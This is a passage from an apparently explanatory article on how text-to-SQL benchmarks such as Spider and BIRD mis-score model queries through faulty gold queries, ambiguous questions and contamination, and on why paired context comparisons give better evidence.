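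Zhu and colleagues give a similar case from BIRD. The question is how much a customer spends on an average book order. The generated query instead averages the prices of individual books, but it matches the gold result because each of this customer's orders contains only one book. During training, 32.8% of the queries that matched the gold result were not equivalent to the gold query.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) converts a generated query and the benchmark's reference query into logical formulas, then searches for a small database on which their results differ. For the conditions `id > 1` and `id > 2`, one row with an `id` of 2 is enough, because only the first condition matches it. Applying this test to ten systems on BIRD lowered their reported accuracy by 11.3% to 14.2% and changed their ranking.

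A generated query that differs from the gold query isn't necessarily wrong, because the gold query may itself be faulty. For a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, all ten systems wrote queries that differed from the gold query, but the error was in the gold query. The annotator meant to exclude the value '+-', but the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'` doesn't exclude it.

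### A valid answer marked wrong

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error, in which a reasonable answer is marked wrong. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The gold query returns the driver's ID number, so a system that returns the name gets no credit. The question also doesn't specify a year, although the race has taken place many times.

Scoring on the original Spider already marked some correct queries as wrong. In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023), SQL experts reviewed answers to 102 questions that two leading systems had both apparently failed. They judged that 81.6% of the answers from one of them, a GPT-4 system called DIN-SQL, were correct. This was also the most common problem in a review of Spider's annotations for *SQLoom* (2026), which found 163 cases where the comparison of results had rejected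 a correct query.

Partial credit would help with harmless differences, such as an extra column. *SQLMorph* (2026) proposes two scores: the share of returned cells that are correct, and the share of expected cells that the query returns. If the gold query lists customers' names and the model adds their ID numbers, the model gets 50% on the first score and 100% on the second, but zero on execution accuracy. Partial credit doesn't help when a valid reading of the question leads to a result completely different from the gold query's.

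A stricter test does not solve both problems either. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, used a version of Spider that compares the model's query with the gold query on several databases instead of one. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without knowing how the tests had scored them. They considered 15% to 18% of the accepted answers wrong, but only about 37% of the rejected answers were wrong in their view. The researchers estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective gold query.

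### Models that have already seen the benchmark

Contamination, where a model's training data included the test material, can make context look less useful than it is. If a model has memorized how a public database's tables connect, removing that information from its prompt barely lowers the score. Removing the same kind of information could lower accuracy much more on a company's private database.

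Ranaldi and colleagues' test, which removed keys and sample rows from GPT-3.5's prompts, shows this effect at least in part. As with the hard questions, accuracy on the easy ones held steady at about 90% on Spider but fell from 74% to 62% on the unpublished databases. Someone who tested only on Spider would conclude that keys and sample rows did not help with easy questions.

The other results are less clear. On medium questions, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider than on the unpublished databases, and on the hardest questions it fell by about two points on both. The unpublished set has only 202 questions, or about 50 at each level, so the 12-point drop is about six questions. Human annotators found the two sets equally difficult, which makes it less likely that the unpublished questions were harder.

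*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a different test on six newer models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5 rewrote each question in up to ten ways, and the researchers ranked the versions by how much their grammar differed from the original. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse as the wording changes.

Accuracy fell by more than 10 points on Spider (2018) for the most heavily reworded questions, but hardly changed on BIRD (2023). This pattern fits contamination of the older benchmark, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and a model can be sensitive to wording without having memorised anything. Some rewrites also changed the question's meaning. People judged just over 85% of a sample of 100 rewrites equivalent to the original, although the share was no lower for the most heavily reworded versions.

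Beskorovainyi searched for direct copying on BIRD and found that 4.2% to 5.6% of the queries written by models from 2024 matched the gold query exactly. Some exact matches are likely on simple questions even without copying. The low rate makes large-scale memorisation of the queries unlikely, but a model could still have learned the schemas in training.

### Comparisons that change only the context

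A paired test, which gives the same model the same questions twice and changes only the context, avoids many of these problems. In 2024, BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* listed ChatGPT's accuracy as 39.30% with BIRD's notes in the prompt and 26.77% without them. That 12.5-point difference is much better evidence about the effect of context than the gap between ChatGPT and the top entry at the time, which used a different model and a more elaborate system.

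Faulty gold queries also do less damage in a paired test. If no correct query can match the gold result for a share *e* of the questions, both versions fail on them, and the measured gain is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With *e* = 16%, a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.4. The gain looks smaller, but its direction stays the same.

Comparing scores with more and less context doesn't cancel out benchmark errors if the added context reflects the benchmark's quirks, as BIRD's notes and example queries can. It doesn't cancel out contamination either, because contamination mainly raises the score of the version with less context. Such comparisons are therefore most convincing when the database is unpublished and the context comes from someone who hasn't seen the gold queries.

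Counting the answers that changed gives more information than comparing two accuracy percentages. In Rumiantsau and Fokeev's retail test, adding business definitions corrected 22 of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. If the definitions had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time. An expert who suspects that faulty gold queries produced the gain can start with those 27 questions instead of checking all 99.
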